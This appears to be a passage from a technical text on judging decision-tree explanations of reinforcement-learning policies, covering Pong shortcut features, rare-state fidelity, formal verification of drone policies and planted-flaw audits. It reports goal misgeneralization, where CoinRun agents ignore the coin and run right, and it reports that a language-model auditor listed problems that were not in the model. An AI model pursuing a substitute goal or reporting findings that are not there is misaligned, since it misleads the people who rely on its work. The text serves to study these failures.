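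Both kinds of agent beat the human reference score of 14.6 in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The tree-based agents averaged 17.2 and the screen-based networks averaged 16.4, while random play scored −20.7.

In the state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree's path relied on the gap between the two paddles instead of the ball. This odd choice led them to study how the opponent moves. They ran a random agent for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6%.

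A rough calculation shows why an agent could rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle on the screen have the same average and are spread evenly over a range of about 156 pixels, a correlation of 99.6% implies a typical gap of about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that keeps its centre level with the opponent's paddle will usually still hit the ball. The correlation might be lower in a skilled agent's games, since a skilled agent wins points by hitting shots that the opponent can't reach. Delfosse and colleagues also note that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal than the ball.

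Both kinds of agent played no better than at random once the opponent was invisible, but the task doesn't require an agent to see the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent and other features they considered irrelevant from the input, then trained new tree-based agents. These agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. No one could have told from an average of 17.2 or 17.5 in the ordinary game which agents needed to see the opponent.

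Agents that earned an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball didn't rely on the opponent either. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a good player needs to see only the ball and its own paddle, because the opponent always plays by the same rule. An agent in that paper learned from recorded games with parts of the screen masked, and it played well by aiming for the corners, where the opponent couldn't return the ball.

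### What came from the tree and what came from the test

The tree prompted the suspicion. The screen-based networks' importance maps had also correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they marked everything that moved, so nothing stood out. The tree showed one specific relation, which was surprising enough to investigate and suggested what to change in the game.

However, the tree was weak evidence about the screen-based networks because it copied a different network with different inputs. Even for the small network it did copy, the path through the tree doesn't establish which features the network used. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were so closely correlated that VIPER could have produced a tree that tests the paddle from a network that follows the ball. The tree-based agents' collapse shows what the trees need, since the trees were choosing the actions, but it doesn't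 show what the small network used.

The conclusion that the screen-based networks needed to see the opponent comes entirely from the test that hid it from them. Delfosse and colleagues could have run that test without fitting a tree, if they had thought of it. They were also lucky with the tree they got, because one that tested the ball might have played the ordinary game just as well and seemed to confirm that the agents played sensibly. This is a practical reason to look at several trees of similar fidelity. If any of them relies on a feature that a good player wouldn't need, the analyst can test whether the agent relies on it too.

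### Follow-up tests with a visible opponent

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. They did this by overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory with its previous value. The change breaks the link between the opponent's height and the ball's height just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. It should also make the game easier, since the opponent starts each return from a worse position.

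They included Pong among 17 altered games. None of the agents had trained on the altered version:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO, from the screen | 18 | −15 |
| PPO, from object masks | 18 | 12 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The DQN and the screen-based PPO network went from winning easily to losing heavily, although every object was still on the screen. This result is stronger evidence than the invisible-opponent test that these networks depend on where the opponent's paddle is.

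Networks that fail against a motionless opponent may still use the ball. A network that moved up only when the ball and the opponent were both above its paddle would also fail, like the tree in the example that requires both features. The importance maps, which marked both objects, are consistent with this too. Hiding the ball while the opponent kept following it would help separate the two explanations. If a network still returned most shots, it could hardly be relying on the ball.

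Agents depended on the opponent to different degrees. IMPALA, which trains an agent on experience from many copies of a game in parallel, produced one whose score fell only from 9 to 6, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The agent in the third row received masks that remove the background and leave only the objects. It had the same ordinary score as the screen-based PPO agent but kept most of it when the opponent stopped. It also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the masks may not be the only reason for the difference. An analyst can't infer from the 2024 result that a new Pong agent relies on the opponent, and has to test that agent.

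Blüml and colleagues wanted to confirm that the altered games were no harder for people. In Pong, the average human score rose slightly, but this is weak evidence. The participants had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes and were losing badly in the ordinary version, so their scores had little room to fall, and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap widely. The way the altered game works is a better argument that it is easier.

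These tests are becoming easier to run. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer library of Atari games, includes the version in which the opponent stops and one in which it moves at random. The random version is useful because a motionless opponent is itself unusual. If an agent plays well against both, its success can't depend on the opponent's paddle showing where the ball is.

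## Rare states, unfamiliar states and verified properties

Action fidelity is an average over visited states, so rare situations barely affect it. Suppose a network that lands the simulated spacecraft fires the main engine whenever the craft falls fast, but shuts it off if a leg sensor wrongly reports contact with the ground. If this happens in 1 of every 10,000 visited states, a tree that ignores the sensor can still match the network in 99.99% of them. An engineer would want to know about this failure, which would occur in about one in every hundred episodes of 100 steps.

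A test set may contain none of the rare states where the tree and the policy disagree. If such states make up one in 10,000 visits, a sample of 20,000 independent visited states will contain two on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^20,000, or about 0.14. If two appear, the tree scores 99.99%, which most readers would treat as perfect. The individual disagreements are therefore worth reading even when there are very few.

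### How a tree loses its rare branches

In this example, a training set of 100,000 states contains about ten sensor faults. CART could separate them with one or two tests, but the usual settings for keeping a tree small prevent it. If every leaf must hold at least 50 training states, the ten faults share a leaf with at least 40 ordinary states, and the tree assigns the ordinary action to all of them.

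Pruning has the same effect. CART's standard method adds a penalty for each leaf and keeps a branch only if it corrects enough errors to outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, an extra leaf has to correct at least 100 of the 100,000 training states, and this one corrects ten. A method that cuts the least-visited nodes first, like the one in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, would start with this kind of branch. Checking the return after each cut may not save the branch, because a rare mistake hardly lowers the average. If losing the branch lowers the return by 300 points in 1% of episodes, the average falls by 3 points. That is less than the standard error of an average over 100 test episodes, which is 5 points when returns have a standard deviation of 50.

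VIPER protects some rare branches because it samples states more often when a mistake there would lose a lot of reward. If a mistake loses 80 times as much reward during a sensor fault as in other states, the ten fault states make up nearly 800 of the 100,000 samples in the resampled training set, which is more than enough for them to get their own leaf. But these samples are copies of the same ten states, so the tree's thresholds may reflect their accidental features. VIPER also doesn't protect rare behaviour in states where mistakes lose little reward, though that behaviour may still matter to someone who wants to explain the network.

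### Sampling for rare states

To get more than ten cases, the analyst has to look for them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for rare failures of a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand:

1. During training, they recorded each episode's starting posture and whether the agent fell.
2. They trained a second network on these records to predict the risk of a fall from the starting posture.
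3. They drew many postures at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

Random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall, and the guided search took 33. The guided search works because early versions of an agent fail often enough to learn from, but it depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways. An analyst could adapt it to find disagreements between a tree and a network, using small or early trees as the less reliable versions. Each check would take little compute, since comparing two actions in one state doesn't require a whole episode.

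Deliberate sampling distorts the fidelity score unless the analyst corrects for it. Let *p*(*s*) be a state's share of visited states, *q*(*s*) the probability with which the analyst draws it, and *d*(*s*) 1 if the tree and the network disagree there and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate of the disagreement rate is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,d(s_i).$$

Uesato and colleagues use the same weights to estimate how often an agent fails. The estimate is right on average as long as every visited state where a disagreement occurs has some chance of being drawn under *q*.

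Suppose the analyst tests 1,000 states with a sensor fault and 1,000 without. A tree disagrees with the network in 900 of the fault states and 10 of the ordinary ones, so the raw disagreement rate is 45.5%. The weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 for a fault state and 0.9999/0.5 = 1.9998 for an ordinary state, so the corrected rate is (900 × 0.0002 + 10 × 1.9998)/2,000, or about 1%. The analyst can then report 99% fidelity overall and 10% during sensor faults. A random test set would almost certainly have missed the second figure.

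The weights become very large if *q* nearly excludes some common states. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a way to put an upper limit on a small failure probability. It prevents very large weights by mixing draws from suspected failure regions with draws from the ordinary distribution. If half the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly keep some choices uniformly random when they select risky situations for training robots.

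Adding rare states to a training set of fixed size can lower accuracy on common ones. He and colleagues demonstrated this on a small classification task with one main rule and ten regions of exceptions. They trained a neural network on two different mixtures of 110 examples. The first covered all ten exception regions but little of the ordinary territory, while the second covered more ordinary territory but only one exception region. On the nine exception regions missing from the second mixture, the network was 77.2% accurate with the first mixture and 45.4% with the second. On ordinary cases, it was 70.8% accurate with the first and 92.4% with the second. A tree with a fixed number of leaves has a similar trade-off, because each leaf it uses for a rare case is unavailable for common ones. He and colleagues keep their robots' original policy for ordinary situations and switch to a specially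 trained one when the predicted risk is high. Someone explaining a network could likewise fit one tree to ordinary operation and a second, small tree to the sensor faults.

### States outside the training conditions

Extra sampling can't help with situations that nobody thought to produce, but a tree still chooses an action in them. The three-leaf CartPole tree from the earlier example pushes right whenever the angular velocity is above 0.01. It was fitted to eight states in which the pole's angle lay between −0.03 and 0.04. If the pole leans far to the left, with an angle of −0.20, and is turning slowly right at 0.05, the network's sum is −0.60 + 0.05 = −0.55, so the network pushes left. The tree pushes right, as it would at any angle with that angular velocity.

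Outside the conditions it was fitted in, a simplified model can make the original look better or worse than it is. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to close brackets in the right order. They then simplified the part of each network that determines which earlier brackets affect a prediction, in one test by reducing it to four dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version often differed from it, so anyone relying on the simplification would have wrongly expected the original to fail.

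Another simplification, which let only the highest-scoring bracket affect the prediction, had the opposite fault. It matched the original on new patterns, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. For networks trained on Java code, simplified versions matched the originals less closely on other programming languages, but about equally well on more deeply nested Java.

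Friedman and colleagues studied transformers rather than trees, and they changed only one part of a network. A distilled tree keeps none of the network's parts, so there seems even less reason to expect it to match the network in conditions where nobody has compared them.

### When a rare situation becomes common

The network itself may behave surprisingly in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that ignored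 the coin would have run into it in 55.50%.

A tree that heads for the coin and a tree that heads right could match such an agent equally well on the training levels. Their fidelity could differ only on levels with the coin elsewhere. Agents were much better at pursuing the coin when it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a share α of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute such as "go right". A policy that pursues the substitute can be optimal in the other levels and lose at most 1 in each level that distinguishes the two goals, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α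 is no larger than ε, it accepts this policy. For example, if the coin is out of place in 0.5% of levels and the tolerance is 1%, training can accept a policy that always goes right.

A tree's fidelity also depends on how often each kind of state occurs. The tree that ignores the leg sensor disagrees with the network in 0.01% of visited states. If the sensor breaks and gives a false reading in half of all states, the disagreement rate rises to about 50%, although neither policy has changed.

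Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions can also be orderly enough to need its own explanation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to walk to coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. They used some of the pairs to score every object for each agent. In 89.73% of the held-back pairs, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often. Some preferences dated from a first stage of training and persisted after the agent had trained on a different object. A tree fitted to an agent's behaviour in its final training task would have had no examples of these choices to learn from.

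### Easier versions of Atari games

The altered Pong in which the opponent stands still is one of many changes that Blüml and colleagues made to Atari games. Most were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother has to reach her joey, and they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. They also made the drifting ice floes in Frostbite stand still, took the enemies out of Seaquest, and coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout. None of the agents had trained on these versions. The table gives each agent's score before and after the change, averaged over the middle half of its episodes:

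| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, still floes | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

Across the 15 games that people also played, IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten, and the other deep networks did worse. Part of a drop can come from the game itself. In Kangaroo, for example, removing the monkeys also removes the points earned by punching them. But people's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including all five in the table, so points were still available. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Kangaroo agents had learned to prioritize killing enemies over reaching the joey.

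When the colour of the paddle and ball in Breakout changed, the PPO network's score fell from 391 to 4, so its actions must have changed. A distilled tree that tests only the positions and speeds of the paddle and ball could not have predicted this, however well it matched the network in the ordinary game, because colour isn't among its inputs.

Agents whose policy is itself a tree did better. Those built by Delfosse and colleagues lost less than 30% of their score in nine of the 15 games. This supports using such trees as controllers, but it doesn't make them better at predicting what a network trained on pixels will do.

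### Proofs about a tree that does the acting

For some tasks, formal verification can check a tree's behaviour in every state of a mathematical model, including states that no test run has reached. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER largely for this purpose. They intended to deploy the trees themselves, so a proof about a tree applied to the controller whether or not the tree agreed with the original network.

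One proof concerns a 31-node tree that VIPER produced for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. Both the tree and the ball's movement follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so the game can be written as a set of linear inequalities. An automatic solver then searched for a starting state in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would fail to return there within a fixed number of steps. If no such state exists, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball comes back.

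The solver found a case in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had earned a perfect score in testing, as had the network it copied. Either adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer removed the fault. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Every run took under five seconds.

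Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not have this fault, though it might have others. Anyone who had assessed the network by examining the tree would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. The repaired tree provably never loses, but that proof doesn't cover the network.

They also proved that a CartPole tree with a single test keeps the pole up while the cart moves right. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In a related task, the controller had to bring the cart and pole back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree did this, even though the tree had a perfect score, so they distilled a new tree from a classical controller and verified that one.

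Neural networks are much harder to verify than decision trees. For the 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how much the features could change before the tree's action changed. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out on the fifth after an hour. The comparison used a separate network, trained on the same seven features as the tree.

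A proof about a tree would also hold for a network if the two chose the same action in every possible state. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this functional equivalence from empirical fidelity, which is agreement on a finite set of points. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes such trees for two standard control tasks, and verifying them took much less time than verifying the networks. A weaker option is to calculate the probability of disagreement within a region. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) does this for a network and a small group of trees, in the region surrounding each of 100 test inputs. Most distilled trees have neither a proof of equivalence nor a calculated probability of disagreement.

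### Trees as stand-ins for drone networks

Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, who wrote *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verified decision trees to assess the networks that the trees copied. Five simulated drones have 200 steps to find three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone sees only its surroundings and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within range. The networks would still control the drones after the trees were verified, so the trees' fidelity matters a great deal here.

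Farooq and Iqbal fitted one tree per drone with CART. When the trees could test only the 14 numbers in a drone's own observation, they matched the networks in 78.2% of held-out states. Adding distances and other spatial features raised this to 89.4%, features of the messages to 94.7%, and features of the task's progress to 97.9%. Part of the gain came from giving the trees information from the messages, which the networks already had but the 14 numbers don't include.

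They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with finitely many states. The model departs from the trees in two ways:

- Each leaf takes its action only with a certain probability, 0.94 on average, and otherwise a random one. The probability is the share of held-out states at that leaf in which the network takes the leaf's action.
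- PRISM follows two drones at a time, while a statistical summary of 1,000 recorded runs represents the others. The collision probability for the team is the sum over all ten pairs.

The model satisfied 16 of the 18 properties tested, including all five about safety. For example, the probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. It failed the other two because the drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes instead of the required 50%, and divided up roles less often than required.

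### What 97.9% agreement guarantees

To see how much of this carries over to the networks, imagine a tree and a network starting in the same state and meeting the same chance events. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states. The network can therefore fail in an episode where the tree succeeds only if the two disagree at least once. If they disagree in a share ε of the network's visited states, an episode of *T* steps contains *T*ε disagreements on average, and the probability of at least one can't be larger than that. So

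$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+T\varepsilon,$$

where each *p* is the probability of failure during an episode. The argument doesn't require disagreements to be independent.

With *T* = 200 and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the added term to at most one percentage point for a single drone, ε must be at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, a fidelity of at least 99.995%. A team of five makes 1,000 decisions per episode, so the same guarantee for the whole team would need at least 99.999%.

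The bound can't be tightened without more information. If the tree never crashes, and the network disagrees with it once in every hundred episodes and crashes each time, the network's failure probability is exactly *T*ε.

It is more practical to count episodes, because the argument depends only on the probability that an episode contains any disagreement. That probability is much smaller than *T*ε if disagreements come in clusters. If an analyst runs the networks for 300 independent episodes and the trees would have chosen the same actions throughout, the probability is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The drone trees fall far short of this. At 97.9% fidelity, if disagreements were independent, a single drone's tree would match its network throughout only 1.4% of episodes.

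### What the simulation adds

Since the bound was no help, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and measured six of the 18 properties directly:

| Property | Model built from the trees | Networks in simulation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Drones keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
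| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The simulation is good evidence that the networks collide in fewer than 1% of episodes under these conditions. But this evidence comes from the networks' own behaviour, so it would be just as strong without a fitted tree.

All six differences between the model and the networks on the safety properties are larger than the margin of error, so their probabilities are measurably different, although Farooq and Iqbal describe the differences as within the 95% confidence intervals. The networks did better than the model on every property, which is reassuring, but nothing in the method prevents the model from overestimating safety. The simulation left out two of the five safety properties, so the only evidence for those comes from the model.

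The researchers also found that 68% of disagreements between the trees and networks occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone. They think this is why the safety figures match closely. But 7% of 4.2 disagreements is about 0.3 per drone in a full-length episode, which is a lot of chances for the networks to act differently from the trees when a collision is close.

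The trees are still useful for finding situations to test. Simulation is slow for very rare events, since ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure. PRISM can calculate such a probability directly for the model, and the full set of checks for five drones took 52 minutes. An engineer can also trace the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which reduces a tree of about 1,800 leaves to a readable subtree of 8 to 15 nodes. Each path describes a situation in which the drones might collide when the networks control them, and running the networks there would show whether they do.

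All these figures are for drones that start in random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the results could differ if the drones start clustered together or near the boundary, and they point out that PRISM can repeat the checks for other starting positions without new trees. Those checks would show only what the existing trees do. The 97.9% agreement between the trees and the networks comes from episodes with random starts, so an engineer would have to measure agreement for clustered starts before applying the new results to the networks.

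## Testing an explanation against the network itself

Agreement on recorded states can't show whether a tree and a network respond to the same features. To find out, an analyst has to make a change, use the explanation to predict what the network will do, and then run the network to check. The analyst can change one feature, every feature in turn, the network's own rule, or its internal activations. Tests later in this list can support stronger claims but take more work.

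### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers often skip even the simplest test of an explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used importance maps as evidence, and found further experimental evidence for only three. Some of the 46 were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

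Atrey and colleagues recommend restating each claim to specify the objects involved, what the agent has learned about them, and what it should therefore do. The researcher then changes the state of the game, not just the pixels on the screen. They tried this on Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Many people believe that agents learn to aim at a gap in the wall, and an importance map did highlight the gap. But when the researchers moved the gap by rearranging the bricks, the highlighting didn't move with it. The map is therefore poor evidence that the agent aims at gaps, although recording where the agent sends the ball would test that belief more directly.

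The same approach works for a tree or a SHAP chart:

1. Choose one feature that the explanation relies on and one that it leaves out. Write down how the network's action should change when each of them changes.
2. Take a sample of visited states and change one of the two features in each, making sure that the environment could produce the result.
3. Run the network on the original and changed states.
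4. Compare its responses with the predictions for both features.

The obvious way to test a tree's explanation is to change the input so that it breaks a condition on the path to the chosen action. Dembinsky and colleagues found only one publication among their 362 that tests a surrogate's rules this way. Changing a feature that the explanation omits is just as important, because otherwise the analyst could confirm everything in the explanation and still miss something the network depends on.

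The tree that moves up when the ball is above the agent's paddle (B is yes) predicts that reversing B will always change the network's action and that reversing the opponent's position (E) never will. In fact, the network's action always changes when E is reversed and never when B is. The game can produce the states needed for this test, since B and E differ in 1% of visited states.

Changing only one feature in the real game requires care. Both B and E are measured from the agent's paddle, so moving that paddle could change both. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling for a change that unintentionally alters something else that matters. The analyst can avoid this by moving the ball instead. If the network sees the last four frames, the ball has to shift by the same distance in all four, or the ball will seem to jump.

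A network may use a feature even if changing that feature doesn't change its action. Suppose it moves up only when B and E are both yes. If both are no, reversing either one alone leaves the action unchanged, but if both are yes, reversing either one changes it. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that removing a feature may have no effect when another feature carries the same information. The analyst should therefore start from several kinds of state, and change features in pairs as well as one at a time. A change in the action is easier to interpret, because it shows that the action depends on the feature in states like those tested, as in the Pong games where the opponent stood still.

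### Measuring attribution agreement

Repeating the test for every feature in many states shows how similarly the tree and the network respond overall. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, define a measure of this for language models that answer yes/no questions. For a question *x*, a model's log-odds are

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

The researchers delete one piece of the text, such as a sentence, and record the change in the log-odds, Δℓ. If *S* is the surrogate, *T* is the model it stands in for, and *r* is the Pearson correlation, the two measures are

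$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T).$$

*F*_pred compares the models' answers over all the questions. *F*_attr compares their responses over all the deletions, so it measures attribution agreement.

To apply the formulas to the two-feature example, code the action as 1 for up and 0 for not up, because the log-odds of a deterministic policy are infinite. Then reverse each feature in turn in every visited state, and record how each policy's action changes:

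| The tree moves up when | Action fidelity | *r*² of actions | *r*² of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is yes | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| B is yes | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Both are yes | 99.5% | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Either is yes | 99.5% | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The tree that tests B and the network never respond to the same changes, so their responses have no correlation. The trees that test both features respond to E in only half of the visited states, and they also respond to B, which the network never does. The four trees have similar scores in the first two columns but different scores in the last.

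Chlenski and colleagues applied both measures to every pair of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used 3,270 questions, each with a passage of text. The median *r*² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for responses to deleted sentences. For comparison, shuffling the responses gave 0.175, and repeating the measurements on the same model gave at least 0.913, so 0.451 reflects real but partial agreement between models. When they deleted single words rather than whole sentences, the median for responses fell to 0.168.

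These were separate models, not distilled copies, so the figures don't reveal how large the gap is for a tree fitted to a network. Part of the gap also comes from the way *F*_pred works. If two models both give high log-odds when the correct answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, they will correlate well over all the questions, even if their confidence varies independently within each group. A response is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so this shared offset cancels out. Looking at each correct answer separately removes it from the predictions too:

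| Questions | Median *r*², predictions | Median *r*², responses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for one answer and slightly reverses for the other. It reverses strongly when both models are right, but keeping only those questions also narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. The safer conclusion is that prediction scores can't substitute for measuring responses, not that models generally agree more on reasons than on answers. A tree and a network may also agree mainly because the right action is obvious in most states. If both models output probabilities, the analyst can check this by grouping states by the network's preferred action and computing the two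 measures within each group.

Agreement on responses can also vary between inputs. Chlenski and colleagues used a Qwen model to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. The prediction was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. An analyst explaining a policy should report attribution agreement separately for different situations, such as ordinary flight and the last few metres of a landing.

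A surrogate whose responses were exactly opposite to the network's would still have an *r*² of 1, because *r*² doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation or the scale of the responses. Reporting *r* and the average size of the responses would reveal differences in sign and scale. Deletions and feature changes can also create inputs that neither model normally receives. Perfect agreement on single changes doesn't guarantee agreement when two features change together.

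Few researchers make this comparison for surrogates. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 34 publications compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's, and three compare the reasons behind them. One way to compare the reasons is to compute SHAP values for both models and count how many of the top features match. The result depends on all the choices made in computing those values, so changing the features directly seems better when the network can be run.

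### Planting a rule for the explanation to find

Nobody knows in advance everything a trained network depends on, so nobody can tell how much an explanation has missed. An analyst can instead plant a rule in a model and check whether the explanation reveals it.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models, including neural networks and ensembles of trees, on records from a large clinical trial. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding a known function to its output. Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

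- It predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- Its predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could query the models but not look inside them. It audited all 32 models three times without being told which had flaws, and for each it wrote a surrogate formula and a list of problems. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the audits began.

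The surrogates had a mean *R*² of 0.976, and the auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the auditor found the flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The auditor missed the smallest of the reversals, which made visuospatial disorder, an established risk factor, lower the predicted risk of death. That flaw was in a logistic regression, the type of model for which the surrogates were most accurate, with a mean *R*² of 0.995. A very accurate surrogate can therefore come with a list of problems that omits a real fault. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which three kinds to look for. The language model's instructions also listed these kinds, so the study doesn't show whether it would find a kind of flaw they didn't list.

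The auditor also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed. Most of those were real but smaller than the threshold, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models. A planted test therefore needs clean models as well as flawed ones, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting everything.

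The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms. A 42-term formula fitted by an analyst had a mean *R*² of 0.959. The shorter formula may well be worth the small loss of accuracy to someone who has to read it.

Researchers have also begun to build preferences into reinforcement learning policies deliberately. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes three policies trained with different rewards to play Crafter, an open-world game. One policy earns extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earns it for a large inventory, and the third loses reward for attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and predicts the policy's decisions in new states. Predicting the policy's own decisions is a better test than the one Qian and Zhao gave their 30 participants, who had to infer the tree's action rather than the network's.

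However, rewarding a preference doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn it, as the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin showed. Researchers therefore need to confirm that each policy has the intended preference before using it to grade explanations. An explanation that names a correlated feature may also make correct predictions, unless some test states separate that feature from the one the policy uses.

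An analyst can be sure that a policy follows a rule by adding the rule to its output, as Liu and Yang did with their models. For the simulated spacecraft, the analyst could copy the network and make the copy shut off the main engine whenever one leg sensor detects contact and the other doesn't. Someone who doesn't know which network was changed would then look for the rule in trees fitted to both. Repeating this with rules that apply in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of visited states would show how rare a behaviour can be before the tree misses it.

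If the method finds the planted rule, that supports the claim that it can find rules of that kind, size and frequency. It doesn't show that the explanation of the original network is correct, because that network's own rules may be subtler than the planted one. Dembinsky and colleagues found no planted-answer test for surrogates, and suggest this is because several equivalent surrogates could all be right. It is therefore fairest to score whether the reader finds the rule, whatever form the tree takes.

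### Probing and altering activations

None of these tests can show how a network computes its actions. To learn that, researchers have to change the network's activations as well as observe them. Chlenski and colleagues found that language models distribute attention across a text in very similar ways (median *r*² of 0.904). Yet one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's responses to deletions (median *r*² of about 0.002).

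Some of the most detailed internal studies of a trained policy concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game to predict the consequences of a move. They still solve more puzzles when they have extra time before their first move. This looks like planning, but a large collection of learned habits might have the same effect. A decision tree that reproduced every move would be consistent with either explanation.

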